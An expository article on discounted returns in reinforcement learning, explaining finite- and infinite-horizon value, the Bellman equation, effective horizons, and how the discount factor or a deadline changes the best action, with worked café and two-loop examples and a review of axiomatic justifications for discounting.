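# Discounted returns in reinforcement learning: how value is defined over a finite horizon and what the discount factor does

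## Returns, horizons and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. An action taken now can change which rewards are available later, so the program tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, not just the next one. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Researchers disagree about what γ is for. Some treat it as part of the task, some treat it as a setting that makes learning easier, and some would drop it for tasks that have no end.

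### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. It is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

A café with one espresso machine can serve as an example. At the start of each hour, the barista finds the machine clean or clogged and either serves coffee or descales the machine. An hour of serving from a clean machine earns a reward of 4 and leaves the machine clean or clogged with probability ½ each. An hour of serving from a clogged machine earns 1, and the machine stays clogged. Descaling takes the whole hour, earns nothing and always leaves the machine clean. The Markov assumption holds because the chance of clogging is the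 same however long the machine has been running. If limescale built up gradually, the state would also have to include the hours since the last descaling.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state and, if there is a deadline, at each step. For example, if the barista always serves when the machine is clean and always descales when it is clogged, every probability in the policy is 0 or 1. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what the café earns, so we can ask how much it can expect to earn.

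### Value with a deadline

Let the horizon H be the number of steps over which rewards count, and number the steps from t = 0 to H − 1. Write s_t for the state at step t and r_t for the reward from the action taken there. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The finite-horizon value of a policy is the expected return:

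V_t(s) = E[ Σ from k = t to H − 1 of γ^(k−t) r_k | s_t = s ]

The symbol E stands for an average over the randomness in both the policy and the transitions. The bar means "given that the state at step t is s". The discount factor γ does not have to be below 1 here, because a finite number of bounded rewards always has a finite sum. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the discount factor out of its finite-horizon definition for this reason.

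Sometimes the state in which things end matters too. The café may have to hand the machine to an evening shift that pays extra for a clean one. A terminal reward g(s_H), which depends on the state after the last action, covers such cases, and it enters the sum with weight γ^(H−t):

V_t(s) = E[ Σ from k = t to H − 1 of γ^(k−t) r_k + γ^(H−t) g(s_H) | s_t = s ]

To compute either version, take the first reward out of the sum. Every term that remains contains at least one factor of γ, and dividing that factor out leaves the return from step t + 1. By the Markov assumption, the expected size of that return depends only on the next state, so it equals V_(t+1) of the next state. Hence

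The value of a policy satisfies the recursion V_t(s) = E[ r_t + γ V_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) | s_t = s ], with V_H = 0, or V_H = g if there is a terminal reward g.

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who built the theory of dynamic programming around it in the 1950s. The calculation starts at the deadline and works backwards. In the café example, H = 3, γ = 0.9 and there is no terminal reward.

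- Step 2, the last hour: a clean machine is worth 4. A clogged one is worth 0, because the barista spends the hour descaling.
- Step 1: a clean machine is worth 4 + 0.9 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 0) = 5.80. A clogged one is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.60.
- Step 0: a clean machine is worth 4 + 0.9 × (½ × 5.80 + ½ × 3.60) = 8.23. A clogged one is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5.80 = 5.22.

A forward calculation gives the same result. If the machine starts clean, it is clean at steps 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1, ½ and ¾, so the expected rewards are 4, 2 and 3, and 4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 8.23. The forward sum must be repeated for each starting state, whereas one backward pass gives the value of every state at every step. If the evening shift pays 2 for a clean machine, the same pass starts from V_3(clean) = 2 and V_3(clogged) = 0 and gives step-0 values of 9.14 for clean and 6.31 for clogged.

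The same clean machine is thus worth 8.23 with three hours to go, 5.80 with two and 4 with one. Value depends on the time remaining because fewer steps leave less reward to collect, and because some actions, such as descaling, bring rewards only later. In the last hour, descaling is wasted, while serving from the clogged machine earns 1. The best action can therefore also depend on the time remaining.

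When rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, t and H matter only through H − t. Some papers therefore index value by the number of steps left. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) writes v(s, h) for the best achievable value with h steps remaining, and sets v(s, 0) = 0. *CC-AOS* (2026) also counts down, but its problem has a terminal term. A decision-maker may pay for more observations before stopping, and V_0(s) = g(s) is the cost of stopping on the evidence in hand. If the café had a lunchtime rush, the time of day would matter as well as the number of steps left. Chen and colleagues allow for this by giving each step its own rewards and transition probabilities.

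### Conventions that differ between texts

Readers who move between sources will find the same quantity in several notations, and some of the differences change the numbers.

Step numbering is the most harmless difference in notation. Chen and colleagues number the steps from 1 to H, so their recursion starts from V_(H+1) = 0, while the one above starts from V_H = 0. Both cover H rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) sums from step 0 to step T inclusive, which gives T + 1 rewards, so a reader who takes T as the horizon will be off by one.

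The time index on the reward also differs between sources. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, writes r_t for the reward that follows the action at step t, as above. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same reward the index t + 1, the step at which the next state appears. Both conventions give the same return as long as the exponent of γ is adjusted to keep the first reward's weight at 1. Combining the index from one convention with the exponent from the other multiplies every reward by an extra factor of γ, which would change the café's 8.23 to 7.41. This error doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes any comparison with a value from another source invalid.

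A larger difference is where discounting begins. The definition above discounts from the current step, but one can also discount from the start of the task, so that the reward at step k has weight γ^k whatever the current step. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) starts with this second definition and finds that the value then depends on t even in a task with no deadline. Multiplying by γ^(−t) removes the dependence and recovers the current-step version. In the café, a clean machine at step 1 is worth 5.80 when discounting from the current step and 0.9 × 5.80 = 5.22 when discounting from the start. The choice between options at step t is the same under both definitions, because γ^t multiplies the value of every option.

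Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also weights rewards by the time step at which they arrive. His discount function can be any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum. This covers both a finite horizon, where the weights are zero after some step, and the usual discounting, where the weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on.

The term "value function" has two meanings. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that control theorists use it only for the best achievable value, which for them is the lowest expected cost, while in reinforcement learning every policy has a value function.

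### Value without a deadline

Many tasks have no natural last step. The infinite-horizon value counts rewards without end:

V(s) = E[ Σ from k = 0 to ∞ of γ^k r_k | s_0 = s ]

With γ = 1, the sum of rewards over an endless task would usually be infinite. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the sum cannot exceed R_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ). The sum is also finite if the task is certain to end. A board game, for example, has no fixed number of moves but does finish, and its end can be modelled as a state that yields no reward and has no exit. Bista distinguishes tasks with a fixed horizon, tasks that end at a variable time, endless tasks with discounting, and endless tasks measured by average reward per step.

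After one step of an endless task, just as much future remains as before, so the value no longer depends on t. The same function V now stands on both sides of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) | s_t = s ]

A function that satisfies this equation is a fixed point because putting it into the right-hand side returns it unchanged. For a given policy, the equation is a set of linear equations, one per state. The café's two equations are V(clean) = 4 + 0.9 × (½ V(clean) + ½ V(clogged)) and V(clogged) = 0.9 × V(clean). Solving them gives V(clean) ≈ 27.59 and V(clogged) ≈ 24.83, both below the upper bound of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. In matrix form the solution is V = (I − γP)^(−1) r, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, r holds the expected reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix.

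The best achievable value, V*, satisfies a similar equation with a maximum over actions a, where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and s′ is the next state:

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) | s, a ] }

The maximum makes this equation non-linear, so the usual approach is value iteration, which starts with any guess U, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. This works because each update multiplies the error by at most γ.

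The proof for a fixed policy shows the idea. Updating two guesses, U and W, adds the same expected reward to both, so the results differ in state s by γ times the expected difference between U and W at the next state. An average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them, so if U and W differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd. The proof for V* also uses the fact that the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest gap between matching entries. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction.

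The update therefore has only one fixed point, because two fixed points at distance d would need d ≤ γd, which forces d to be 0. The update leaves the fixed point unchanged, so if W is the fixed point, k updates reduce the largest error in U to at most γ^k times its starting size. In the café, a guess of zero everywhere is off by as much as 27.59. The largest error after one, two and three updates is 24.83, 21.79 and 19.61, so each is at most 0.9 times the one before. Chen and colleagues calculate that reducing the error to ε takes at most 1/(1 − γ) × log(initial error/ε) updates, however many states there are, although each update takes more computation when there are more states. The argument fails at γ = 1, because two guesses that differ by the same constant in every state stay exactly that far apart however many updates are made.

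The factor 1/(1 − γ) also determines how much errors in the rewards can change a policy's value. Chen and colleagues show that if two reward functions never differ by more than δ, a policy's values under them never differ by more than δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward can change the value by as much as 1.

Ronald Howard introduced the other classical method, policy iteration, around 1960. It computes the value of the current policy, picks the action in each state that looks best under that value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. He had used it to decide which customers should receive Sears catalogues.

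### How far ahead a discounted sum reaches

When value iteration for a fixed policy starts from a guess of zero, the guess after k updates equals the policy's finite-horizon value with k steps remaining. This is why the café's backward pass produced the same 4, 5.80 and 8.23. The contraction therefore also bounds the error from truncating an infinite sum.

The limit can be had directly as well. Stopping after H steps discards the rewards from step H onward, and these come to at most

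γ^H R_max + γ^(H+1) R_max + … = γ^H R_max/(1 − γ)

The largest possible value is R_max/(1 − γ), so the truncation error is at most a fraction γ^H of it. With γ = 0.99, this fraction first falls below 1% at H = 459. Because the bound is relative to the largest possible value, the error can be a much larger share of the value in a particular task. If the only reward arrives at step 600, for example, a sum over 459 steps misses all of it.

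A rougher and more common measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², and so on. An infinite discounted sum has the same total weight as that many undiscounted rewards, so the effective horizon is the natural counterpart of H. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation learning with several agents, extends its infinite-horizon results to finite horizons largely by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. The half-life, the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight, is log(½)/log γ, or about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is close to 1.

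| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward delayed by one effective horizon | Steps that capture 99% of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 | 4,603 |

Each extra nine in γ, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the effective horizon by about ten. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still matter. A reward at that distance keeps more than a third of its full weight, and a planner that ignored everything later could lose more than a third of the largest possible value.

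Some authors define the effective horizon more strictly. Leike's "ε-effective horizon" is the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total weight remains, which for ordinary discounting is log ε/log γ, rounded up. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the stricter definition gives 459 steps, compared with 100 under the common one.

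As γ approaches 1, all these distances grow without bound. In 1962, David Blackwell proved that any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

### Discounted visit counts

One more way of writing value separates how a policy behaves from what its behaviour earns. For each state, add up the probability of being there at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on, with weight γ^t at step t:

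N(s) = Σ from t = 0 to ∞ of γ^t × P(s_t = s)

The discounted visit count of a state, N(s), is the expected number of visits to it, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. The counts over all states add up to the effective horizon, and the value of the policy is the sum, over states, of the count times the expected reward there. For the café with γ = 0.9 and a clean start, N(clean) ≈ 6.90 and N(clogged) ≈ 3.10, which add up to 10. The value is then 6.90 × 4 + 3.10 × 0, which equals the earlier figure of 27.59 up to rounding.

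Chen and colleagues multiply the counts by 1 − γ, which turns them into proportions that add up to 1, here 0.69 and 0.31. *A Model-Free Universal AI* applies the same factor to the return, so that returns stay between 0 and 1 whenever rewards do. On that scale the café's value is 2.76, a weighted average of its hourly rewards. When there is a deadline, authors usually keep a separate set of visit probabilities for each step, like the 1, ½ and ¾ in the three-hour example, because the policy may change between steps.

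If the counts cover pairs of state and action, they contain everything about a policy that affects its value. Two policies with the same counts from the same start have the same value under every reward function that depends only on state and action, so no amount of observing their behaviour can show that one collects more reward than the other.

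## How the discount factor and the deadline change the best action

The café calculations used a fixed policy. When the agent can choose its policy, changing γ or the deadline can change which action is best, even if the states, rewards and probabilities stay the same. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a task that has only one decision.

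### One choice between two loops

The task has nine states, and the agent has a choice in only one. Going left earns 1 at once and then nothing for four steps. Going right earns nothing for four steps and then 2 on the fifth. Either way the agent is back at the choice after five steps, and the task never ends. The larger reward's exact delay is unclear from the paper's caption, which places it "after five time steps". Naik (2019) gives it the weight γ^4 in *Discounting*, a talk on the same task, so it arrives at t = 4.

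Every trip takes five steps, so the value of always going the same way is the value of one trip multiplied by 1 + γ^5 + γ^10 + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ^5):

Always left: 1/(1 − γ^5)

Always right: 2γ^4/(1 − γ^5)

The denominators are the same, so we only need to compare the numerators, 1 and 2γ^4. Right is better when 2γ^4 is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.841.

| γ | Always left | Always right | Better action |
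|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | left |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | right |

Over 1,000 steps, always going right collects a total reward of 400 and always going left collects 200. At γ = 0.8, going left maximizes the discounted return, so an agent that optimizes it perfectly collects half the reward it could have. Naik and colleagues conclude that, for algorithms that choose the action with the highest discounted value, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". Going right is the best action for every γ above 0.841, so it is the Blackwell-optimal choice here.

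### Policies that depend on the clock

With a deadline instead of a discount, the best action depends on how many steps remain. With four or fewer, a trip to the right earns nothing before the deadline, while a trip to the left still earns 1. With five or more, both trips bring the agent back with the same number of steps left, and going right earns exactly 1 more. The best policy for H = 12 is to go right twice and then left with two steps remaining, for a total of 5. No policy that ignores the time remaining can earn more than 4, even if it chooses at random.

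How much risk is worth taking can also depend on the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a car in a slow queue, some distance from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit.

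Suppose a car is one slot from the exit, and overtaking leaves it where it is in the remaining 10% of cases. With one step left, the driver should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, the driver should wait first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, whereas overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

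A discount also makes hurrying more attractive, but its effect doesn't change over time. If the same car has no deadline, always waiting is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ) and always overtaking is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.1γ). Waiting is better when γ is above about 0.857 and overtaking is better below that, however long the car has been in the queue.

A program can learn a policy that depends on the remaining time only if that time is part of its input. Pardo and colleagues trained a widely used algorithm, PPO, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. At γ = 0.99, the version without it often did as well at first but then stopped improving. At γ = 1, its performance often collapsed. Without this input, the program can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, so it can learn only an inaccurate average of their different values.

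In one of these tasks, a simulated hopping robot with access to the clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some extra distance. The fall would ruin a longer run, so the policy is good only if the deadline is part of the task. Often it isn't, and programmers cut training into short episodes only to give the program varied experience. In that case, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state to the return, in effect using it as the terminal reward g. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

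Some tasks come with a different deadline each time. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, proposes two algorithms that adapt to a new time limit without further training. One of them uses an ensemble of discount factors. Such an ensemble could help in the two-loop task, where learning with γ = 0.8 produces the policy for a short deadline and learning with γ = 0.9 produces the policy for a longer one. An agent with both policies could switch between them as time ran down.

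### A cut-off and a fade are different objectives

A task can have both a discount and a deadline. With H = 5 there is time for one trip to the right, which is worth 2 × 0.9^4 = 1.31 at γ = 0.9 and 2 × 0.8^4 = 0.82 at γ = 0.8. Going left is worth 1 at either discount factor. Going right is best only when γ is above 0.841 and at least five steps remain. A longer deadline does not change the 0.841 threshold, because both trips leave the agent in the same state with the same time remaining.

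A discount and a deadline can favor different actions even when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), equals H. In the two-loop task, an undiscounted deadline of five steps favors right, by 2 to 1. A discount of γ = 0.8 without a deadline also has an effective horizon of five steps, but it favors left, by 1.49 to 1.22. The weights add up to 5 in both cases, but a reward on the fifth step has full weight under the deadline and a weight of only 0.41 under the discount.

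A reward of 100 on the sixth step, just past the cut-off, is worth nothing with H = 5 but 32.8 with γ = 0.8. When the effective horizons match, the discounting agent therefore gives less weight to delayed rewards inside the horizon, and more to rewards beyond it, than the agent with a deadline does.

A fixed deadline also gets closer with every step, while an agent with a constant γ discounts future rewards the same way at every step. Such an agent sticks to its plans because the relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, which is not true of other discount curves. In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) compare discounting with receding-horizon control, in which the agent always plans h steps ahead, so the end of the plan moves forward with it. In the two-loop task, an agent that always plans four steps ahead goes left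 forever, whereas with a fixed deadline of four steps it would lose nothing after that deadline.

### Three criteria, three answers

Kaelbling and colleagues also give a small task in which the best action depends on whether the agent maximizes total reward up to a deadline, discounted reward or average reward per step. The agent chooses once among three actions and then follows a fixed path. The diagram labels the three paths with rewards of 2, 10 and 11 but does not show when each reward starts, which can be worked out from the discounted values in the text. At γ = 0.9 the first action has a discounted value of 16.2, which equals 2 × 0.9^2/(1 − 0.9), so it gives a reward of 2 on every step from t = 2. By the same calculation, the second gives 10 on every step from t = 5 and the third gives 11 on every step from t = 6.

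| Criterion | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 5, no discount | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| H = 10, no discount | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| H = 1,000, no discount | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 |
| γ = 0.2, no deadline | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| γ = 0.9, no deadline | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| γ = 0.95, no deadline | 36.1 | 154.8 | 161.7 |
| Average reward per step | 2 | 10 | 11 |

The rows for H = 5 and γ = 0.9 are Kaelbling and colleagues' own figures, and the rest follow from the payment times. One of their statements does not fit. They write that the second action is best over 1,000 steps, but the third earns nearly 1,000 more. The second is ahead only for deadlines of 6 to 15 steps, and at 16 the two are equal. (The survey also gives the shortest deadline as 5 in the text and 4 in the diagram. Its formula counts from t = 0 to h inclusive, so h = 4 means five rewards.)

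The best action is just as sensitive to the discount factor. The second action is best only for γ between about 0.585 and 0.909, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the best action from the second to the third. Someone who picked 0.9 because it is a round number would unintentionally favor the second action over the third.

### Postponing costs

Discounting shrinks future costs as well as future rewards, which can make it worthwhile to delay a cost even when delay has no other benefit. Suppose an agent owes 10 and the debt grows by 10% for every step it goes unpaid. The discounted cost of paying after k steps is 10 × (1.1γ)^k. At γ = 0.9, 1.1γ is 0.99, so each further step of delay slightly lowers the discounted cost and the best policy is never to pay. At γ = 0.95, 1.1γ is 1.045, so the agent should pay at once. In general, delaying a cost is worthwhile whenever it grows by less than 1/γ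 − 1 per step, which is 11.1% at γ = 0.9.

The same effect can be useful. In an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a program balances a pole on a cart and receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. *Exercise Solutions*, a set of worked answers to the book, gives the return as −1 multiplied by γ once for each step of delay before the fall. At γ = 0.9, the return is −1 for a fall on the current step and about −0.35 for a fall ten steps later, so the program gets a higher return by keeping the pole up longer. At γ = 1, the return is −1 no matter when the pole falls, so a program that is bound to drop it eventually would have no reason to hold it up for longer.

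### Adding a constant to every reward

If every policy runs for the same number of steps, adding a constant c to every reward cannot change which policy is best. The value of each policy rises by the same amount, c × (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)), or c/(1 − γ) if the task is endless. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.8, adding 1 to every reward raises both values by 5, to 6.49 and 6.22, so left is still better by 0.27.

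Adding a constant to every reward can change the best action if the agent can end the task. Suppose the agent has a third action at the choice, quitting, which takes one step, earns 4 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, quitting is worth 4 and circling to the right forever is worth 3.20, so quitting is better. If every reward rises by 0.5, the agent receives the extra 0.5 once if it quits but on every step if it circles. Quitting is then worth 4.5 and circling 8.20, so the agent should circle instead.

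Adding a negative constant to every reward can instead make quitting the better action. If quitting earns 0, circling is better, with a return of 3.20. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the return from circling to −1.80 but the return from quitting only to −0.5, so the agent should quit. These reversals happen because rewards stop when the task ends. If the agent kept receiving the constant after quitting, the original ranking would return.

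Designers deliberately add constant rewards to each step to influence behavior. A reward of −1 for every step before the goal, as in *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020), encourages an agent to reach the goal quickly. Many simulated robots receive a bonus for each step they stay upright, to discourage falling, but Pardo and colleagues found that this bonus could also discourage moving. At γ = 1, a robot without access to the clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

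Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to learn, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value, which can be much larger than the differences in value between actions. Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, recommends subtracting a running estimate of the average reward and shows that this makes Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating the value of each action, less sensitive to such shifts.

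### Changing the length of a time step

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. If a robot that made one decision per second now makes two, γ = 0.99 per step multiplies a reward one second away by 0.99^2 ≈ 0.98, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 seconds to 50. Keeping the original preferences requires a discount factor of 0.99^(1/2), or about 0.995, for each half-second step. Similarly, a deadline of H steps must become 2H steps.

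Failing to convert γ when the step length changes can reverse a decision. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.9, the reward of 2 arrives after four steps and is worth 1.31 at the moment of choice. If each step is cut in half, the delay becomes eight steps. If γ stays at 0.9, the reward is then worth only 2 × 0.9^8 = 0.86, less than the 1 available on the left. Changing γ to 0.9^(1/2) ≈ 0.949 restores the value to 1.31, so right remains the better action.

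*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) compares methods at different step lengths δt. It uses γ^δt as the discount factor even for the methods that receive no other adjustment, because a fixed γ would make them unfairly shortsighted at small steps. The fully adjusted methods also multiply rewards by δt. This is right for income that accrues over time, such as the café's 4 an hour, which becomes 2 per half hour. A one-off payment, such as the 2 at the end of the right-hand loop, should stay the same whatever the step length.

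## The view that discounting is part of the task

If the best action depends on γ, whoever defines the task has to specify γ along with the rewards, because a description of the task is incomplete without it. People who hold this view interpret γ either as how strongly someone prefers earlier rewards to later ones or as the probability that the task continues after each step.

### Discounting as a preference

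Economists used discounted sums before reinforcement learning existed. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a model in which a person values a stream of consumption by adding up the utility from each period, with each period's utility multiplied by a constant factor once for every period of delay. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he mainly wanted to measure utility, and the model of choice over time was a side effect.

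Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the model a foundation. He started from preferences between endless streams of consumption and asked what conditions would make those preferences agree with a discounted sum. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream changes its value only slightly.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a stream better or worse.
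- Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later streams does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Stationarity forces the discount weights to be exponential. Suppose someone is indifferent between 9 units of utility today and 10 tomorrow. Under stationarity, delaying both options by a day cannot change the comparison, so they must also be indifferent between 9 tomorrow and 10 the day after. Each day of delay therefore multiplies the weight by 0.9, and a delay of t days gives a weight of 0.9^t. Without stationarity, the same person could instead be indifferent between 99 units tomorrow and 100 the day after, and the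 weights could follow almost any pattern.

Stationarity alone does not put γ below 1. At γ = 1, an endless future outweighs any finite number of periods. As HET Website points out, a planner could then justify ruining the first generation for tiny gains to every later one. Sensitivity rules out γ = 1 because the first period would in effect no longer count.

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) corrects a flaw in Koopmans's proof. He had applied his axioms to every conceivable stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. The paper repairs the proof by considering only streams with a finite discounted value and requiring that the sufficiently remote future hardly affects preferences. The flaw matters little in reinforcement learning, where rewards usually have an upper limit.

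A more serious doubt is whether people's preferences are stationary. If they are, someone who would take one apple today over two tomorrow must also take one apple in 30 days over two in 31, but many people would wait the extra day in the second case. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model and note that its violations led economists to develop other discount curves.

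### A discount that depends on state and action

Koopmans's streams arrive with certainty, while a reinforcement learner acts without knowing exactly what will follow. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore starts from preferences between "prospects". A prospect is a starting state together with the policy that the agent follows from there. He assumes that these preferences do not depend on the time or on earlier history, and he adds seven axioms:

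1. Asymmetry: nobody prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same behavior from a state are equally good there, whatever they would do in situations that never arise.
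6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the future the same way just before and just after it takes an action, as long as it does not yet know the outcome.
7. Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Together they guarantee that one can give each prospect a number U so that the agent ranks gambles by their expected U. Any other numbers that produce the same ranking differ from U only by a positive multiplier and an added constant.

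Dynamic consistency then produces a discount. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider the policies Π that the agent might follow afterwards. One way to rank them is by U(s, aΠ), the value of taking a and then following Π. Another is by E[U(s′, Π)], the expected value of following Π from the next state. By the sixth axiom the two rankings agree, so one set of numbers is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant:

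U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation with Γ(s, a) in place of γ. The argument treats each state and action separately, so the seven axioms allow a constant γ but do not require one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference to four expected-utility axioms and proves that the new axiom's undiscounted case is equivalent to an additivity axiom. An undiscounted sum can therefore have the same kind of foundation as a discounted one.

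Pitis gives an example that no constant γ fits. A walker follows a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path and can step down one level at a time but never up. He assigns a value of 100 to staying on the low path forever, 0 to the middle and 50 to the high one. From the middle path, stepping down is worth 80 if done at once and 70 if done after one more step. From the high path, going straight down to the low path is worth 70 if begun at once and 60 if begun after one more step.

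With γ = 0.9, the extra step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Staying forever would then be worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one, which reverses the assigned order. The same happens at every γ below 1, because the middle path's reward exceeds the high path's by 10 × (1 − γ). Using a multiplier of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path removes the conflict. The rewards become 0 and 25, and staying forever is worth 0 and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as assigned.

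The numbers are invented, and the conflict arises in a model with only one state per path. If the state also recorded how long the walker had been on a path, the designer would have more freedom in choosing rewards. The example shows that reasonable-looking preferences can conflict with a constant γ, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

The multiplier can even exceed 1. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein ruled this out by requiring a bounded value for every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including one action repeated forever. Pitis replies that an agent does not need preferences over sequences that cannot occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move on every turn. In a variant of the cliff task, a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips half the time to the middle path, where the continuation is worth 80. If the reward is 25 and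 the multiplier is 1.2, the value satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. Later rewards get more weight while the walker stays on the high path, but the chance of slipping keeps the expected sum finite.

Pitis also proves a result that weakens the case for treating γ as a fact about the task. For any constant γ below 1, setting each reward to U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the value of a prospect under the optimal policy, gives a Markov decision process with the correct optimal policy and optimal values. If only the optimal policy matters, a designer can therefore choose any γ below 1 and adjust the rewards to fit. The choice matters for an agent that ends up with a worse policy, because the model may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as it does with the high and middle paths.

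### Discounting as a chance of ending

In its other meaning, γ is the probability that the task continues after each step, which requires no preference for early rewards. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which the players' moves determine both the payoffs and the next state. These games have a positive chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains that such a game is therefore certain to end and each player's expected payoff is finite. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Shapley with proving that competitive games of this kind have a discounted value.

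To see where the discount comes from, suppose that a task continues with probability γ after each step, regardless of the states and actions. Let N be the number of steps it lasts. Step t takes place only if the task has continued t times in a row, so P(N > t) = γ^t. Let r_t be the reward that the policy would earn at step t if the task were still running. Whether the task is running is independent of r_t, so the expected contribution of step t is γ^t E[r_t]. Adding up all steps gives

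E[ Σ from t = 0 to N − 1 of r_t ] = Σ from t = 0 to ∞ of γ^t E[r_t]

The left side is an undiscounted total over a task of random length, and the right side is the discounted value of an endless task. If the café has a 10% chance of closing permanently after each hour, a barista who starts with a clean machine and follows the usual policy earns 27.59 on average before the café closes, which equals the discounted value of the endless task at γ = 0.9. The café's expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 hours, so the effective horizon is the expected length of the task.

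The two sides are equal only on average. One café in ten closes after earning 4 in its first hour, while a few stay open for 50 hours or more. An owner who wants to avoid a bad outcome cares about that spread, so the argument assumes the owner is neutral about risk.

It also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the chance that the process ends. Shapley did not need this assumption, because in his games each state and pair of moves has its own stopping probability, as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* describe. One minus that probability serves as γ, and it varies with state and action, as Pitis's multiplier does.

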